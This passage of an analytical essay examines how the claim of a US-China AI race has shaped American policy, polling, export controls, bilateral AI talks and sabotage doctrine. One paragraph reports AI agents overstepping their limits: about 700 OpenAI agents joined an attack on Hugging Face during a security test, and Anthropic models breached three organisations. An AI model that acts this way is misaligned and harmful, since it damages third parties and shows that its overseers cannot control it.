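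Promoters have done less well with the defence budget. The Pentagon's AI requests more than doubled in three years, but the commission had asked for a five-fold rise. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a strategy stating that moving too slowly was now riskier than moving imperfectly, but The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, reports that the budget did not match it. It also reports that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label previously reserved for foreign adversaries, after the company refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Treating a leading American developer this way suggests that the government does not put beating China above everything else.

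Deregulation is hard to place on the scale because it costs the Treasury little and a later president can often reverse it. On his first day in office in 2025, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. Sacks later said that R1, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek released that same day, showed that Trump had been right. But the Republican platform had promised the repeal six months earlier, on the grounds that the order held back innovation and imposed left-wing ideas.

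The claim's influence is easier to see in the AI Action Plan of July 2025, which begins by saying that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. The plan calls for faster permits for data centres, more government purchases of AI and fewer regulations, all of which OpenAI had wanted. However, several officials responsible for AI policy had come from technology investment firms and probably already favoured such policies.

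The promoters suffered their clearest defeat in Congress. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, and supporters warned that without it the United States would lose the race to China. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Many senators wanted to protect existing state laws, such as those on children's safety, and state governments were organised opponents with a lot to lose. Benjamin Friedman's theory of rival interests predicts this kind of result.

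It is harder to tell whether the race claim helped defeat SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests for powerful models. In 2024 a website funded by Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, but his main stated objection was that it singled out large, expensive models regardless of how risky their uses were.

### What Americans tell pollsters

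Most Americans want their country to lead in AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports that 72 per cent rated the importance of American leadership at 6 or more out of 10. The same share rated how concerned they would be if China became the world leader at 6 or more. Neither question mentioned the trade-offs of leading, so a person could give a high score without accepting any particular policy.

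A 2025 survey by Gallup and SCSP did ask respondents to choose between keeping "rules for AI safety and data security", even if this slowed development, and developing AI "as quickly as possible", even if this meant weakening the rules. Eighty per cent chose the rules, 9 per cent chose speed and 11 per cent were unsure. Among Republicans, 79 per cent chose the rules. SCSP had good reason to hope for a different answer, which makes the result more credible. But the question, as Gallup reports it, didn't mention China, and few people would say they were against safety and data security.

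Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* supplies the missing comparison.

| Pollster | Trade-off put to respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025 | Keep safety rules "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly" | 80% in favour |
| Change Research, March 2025 | Stricter rules even if American companies become less competitive globally | Majority in favour |
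| Change Research, April 2026 | Stricter rules "even if it means potentially ceding the lead in AI to China" | Majority in favour |

Change Research, which works mainly for Democrats and progressive groups, surveyed registered voters. Republicans were more likely than other voters to oppose regulation, but more of them supported it than opposed it when the question mentioned China. A majority still favored stricter rules after a year in which politicians and companies talked constantly about the race.

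These results are compatible with RAND's. If the same people had answered both RAND's question about leadership and Gallup's question about rules, at least 52 per cent would have wanted America to lead and to keep the rules even if that slowed development. They may think that America can slow down a little without losing its lead, or that a lead in unsafe technology isn't worth having.

The public also takes the threat seriously. According to Semafor's *Americans less confident in leading AI than 1965 space race* (2025), only 15 per cent were confident that the United States would have the most advanced AI in ten years. Vigers and Lall report in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* that 87 per cent thought AI attacks by foreign governments were at least somewhat likely. As with Iran, many people accept that there is a threat but reject the proposed remedy.

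Comparing polls can't show how much mentioning China changes people's answers, because the pollsters asked different people different questions. To measure that effect, researchers would have to ask half of a sample about slower development and the other half the same question with China added.

### DeepSeek, the break-ins and the chip scandal

DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 is the closest the race claim has come to a Sputnik moment, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called it one. A week later, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in one day. The release was sudden and widely noticed, and it showed that a Chinese company could come close to the best American models. Two months after the release, OpenAI cited R1 as a sign that the American lead was shrinking.

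DeepSeek's effect on policy was modest compared with Sputnik's. Congress banned DeepSeek from the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, and advocates of deregulation gained a talking point. But Scale AI's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, had already run a newspaper advertisement on January 21, before the market panic, telling Trump that America "Must Win the AI War." By the end of the year, the administration had agreed to sell China better chips. A government frightened by a Chinese breakthrough would normally restrict such sales, though it might allow them if it shared Nvidia's view of how to win the race.

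METR, a research group that tests AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face during a security test in July. Anthropic disclosed that year that its models had breached three organisations in badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. These incidents were as vivid as triggering events, but they revealed that American developers could not control their own systems, rather than a threat from China.

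They strengthened the case for restraint, even among people who had promoted the race. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) called for outside evaluators inside the laboratories, coordination between companies on the speed of development, and global cooperation. Trump replied, in effect, that a smart president was all the country needed. Later that month he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on safety controls. By December 3 the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to set up minimum internal controls by the end of January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The race claim may have helped keep the accord voluntary, but Trump disliked regulation anyway.

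A scandal in November advanced export controls more than DeepSeek had. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed says it complies with American export rules. Within days, the Commerce Department issued the rule on overseas data centres. According to the Associated Press's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), a Republican congressman had introduced a bill with much the same aim the year before, and it had already passed the House. This is another example of Kingdon's policy window, since advocates had a solution ready before the event.

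Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that rented access could make up a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026. Yet the administration had been slow to restrict it. Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said four agencies had wanted to blacklist Megaspeed, but the Commerce Department had not done so. Trump suggested that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, might have been trying to protect relations with China. The race claim therefore prevailed over Trump's wish for a trade truce only after the scandal.

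### Talking to the rival

Trump's government was negotiating with China about AI while it spoke of a race. During his visit to Beijing in May 2026, Bessent announced plans for a protocol on AI best practices, meant to keep the most powerful models away from non-state actors. The July break-ins therefore can't have started the talks, although they may have made an agreement more urgent.

After a summit in Washington in September, the American and Chinese governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI (2026)* quotes both texts. The American one refers to "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese one to "AI". Trump uses "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, so the American wording doesn't show that the two governments had agreed to discuss systems more capable than people.

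Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Before the meeting, Bessent said the dialogue would cover how to test advanced models, keep human judgement in control and warn each other of serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Afterwards he said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This would be a broader commitment than the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi that people should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons.

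Trump and Xi's agreement to keep humans in charge of military AI is not yet firm. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) gives both Bessent's account and that of the Chinese state agency, which reported that Xi had urged the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control". That is a more general aim than the military pledge Bessent described. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

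Bessent defended the talks without giving up the race claim. In May he said that China was willing to discuss AI "because we are in the lead", and in November he said the agreement would not affect competition for AI supremacy, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The new chip rule came out three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Belief in a race has so far been compatible with modest cooperation, but no agreement has required either government to slow its own AI development.

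### Sabotage and strikes

Katzke and Futerman warned that a country losing the race might attack. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, and his co-authors Schmidt and Wang base a strategy on this danger in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect rivals to sabotage a state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance. The rivals might begin with spying and covert interference, then move to open cyberattacks and finally physical attacks on data centres. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, and want governments to make it stable, partly by building data centres far from cities.

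Schmidt and Wang had both done much to spread the idea of a race, yet *Superintelligence Strategy* argues against a Manhattan Project for AGI because China would notice the project and might attack it. The threat of sabotage applies to both American and Chinese laboratories. It is meant to deter, but it can do so only if the government making it is prepared to carry it out, so the strategy would require a preventive attack in some circumstances.

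*Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025) questioned the analogy with nuclear deterrence. Michael Mazarr, who had studied the decision to invade Iraq, wrote it with two other RAND researchers. A government that retaliates against a nuclear attack knows that the attack has happened, but to stop a decisive AI system it has to act before the system exists, relying on intelligence about somebody else's research.

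That intelligence would produce many false alarms. Suppose that 10 of every 500 large training runs would lead to a decisive advantage, and that analysts judge each run correctly 90 per cent of the time. They would raise the alarm over 9 of the 10 dangerous runs, but also over 49 of the 490 harmless ones, so more than four in five alarms would be false. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is also much harder to count than aircraft or missiles, so two governments could look at the same facts and each conclude that it would win a war.

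There is no sign of public support for attacks on Chinese AI projects, and pollsters don't seem to have asked about them. In the experiment by Tomz and Weeks, about half of Americans supported a strike on an undemocratic country that was about to build its first nuclear weapon. China already has nuclear weapons that can reach American cities, so support for attacking it would probably be lower. But the early steps in the strategy, such as spying and covert sabotage, need no public support. An advocate would have to persuade only the president and a few officials, and the public might learn of the decision only when China retaliated.

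### Could belief in a race start one?

The argument that the race claim could make itself true has four steps:

1. American officials say that they are racing China for dominance, and they restrict its access to chips.
2. Chinese officials can't be sure that American intentions are defensive, so they put more money into AI and into making their own chips.
3. American analysts treat the Chinese response as proof that the race was real all along.
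4. Each government becomes less willing to accept safety rules that might slow it down.

A small model shows how far this could go. Suppose each country would spend 20 billion dollars on AI for its own reasons, plus half of whatever it thinks the other is spending. If both judge correctly, each spends 40 billion. Now suppose the United States always overestimates Chinese spending by 30 billion. American spending settles at 60 billion and Chinese spending at 50 billion. The American mistake has made China spend an extra 10 billion, but China still spends much less than the 80 billion Americans believe it does. If China ignored American spending, the mistake would not affect Chinese spending.

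The argument depends on how strongly China responds, and the evidence for a response is mixed. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a 2025 conference in Shanghai said the opening line of the AI Action Plan had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. This is direct evidence for the fourth step, but it comes from only one person. The Chinese government has also steered its technology companies away from Nvidia's H200 chip to help domestic chipmakers, even after the United States approved sales. American export controls have given it a good reason to do this, because they showed that a country that depends on foreign chips can lose access to them.

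China was trying to make its own chips well before 2022, and its 2017 AI plan did much to start American fears of a race. To this extent, Chinese policy helped create the American belief, rather than the other way round. China also has economic reasons to invest in AI that would remain even if American officials stopped talking about a race.

After nearly ten years of American warnings, outsiders have still found no concerted Chinese effort to reach AGI. This is evidence against the strong version of the argument, that warnings alone are enough to start a race. The weaker version, that they make a race somewhat more likely, is harder to test. Chinese planning papers that cited American statements or chip controls as reasons for a national AGI project would support it. If China started such a project mainly because its own laboratories had made a breakthrough, the warnings would be much less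 to blame.
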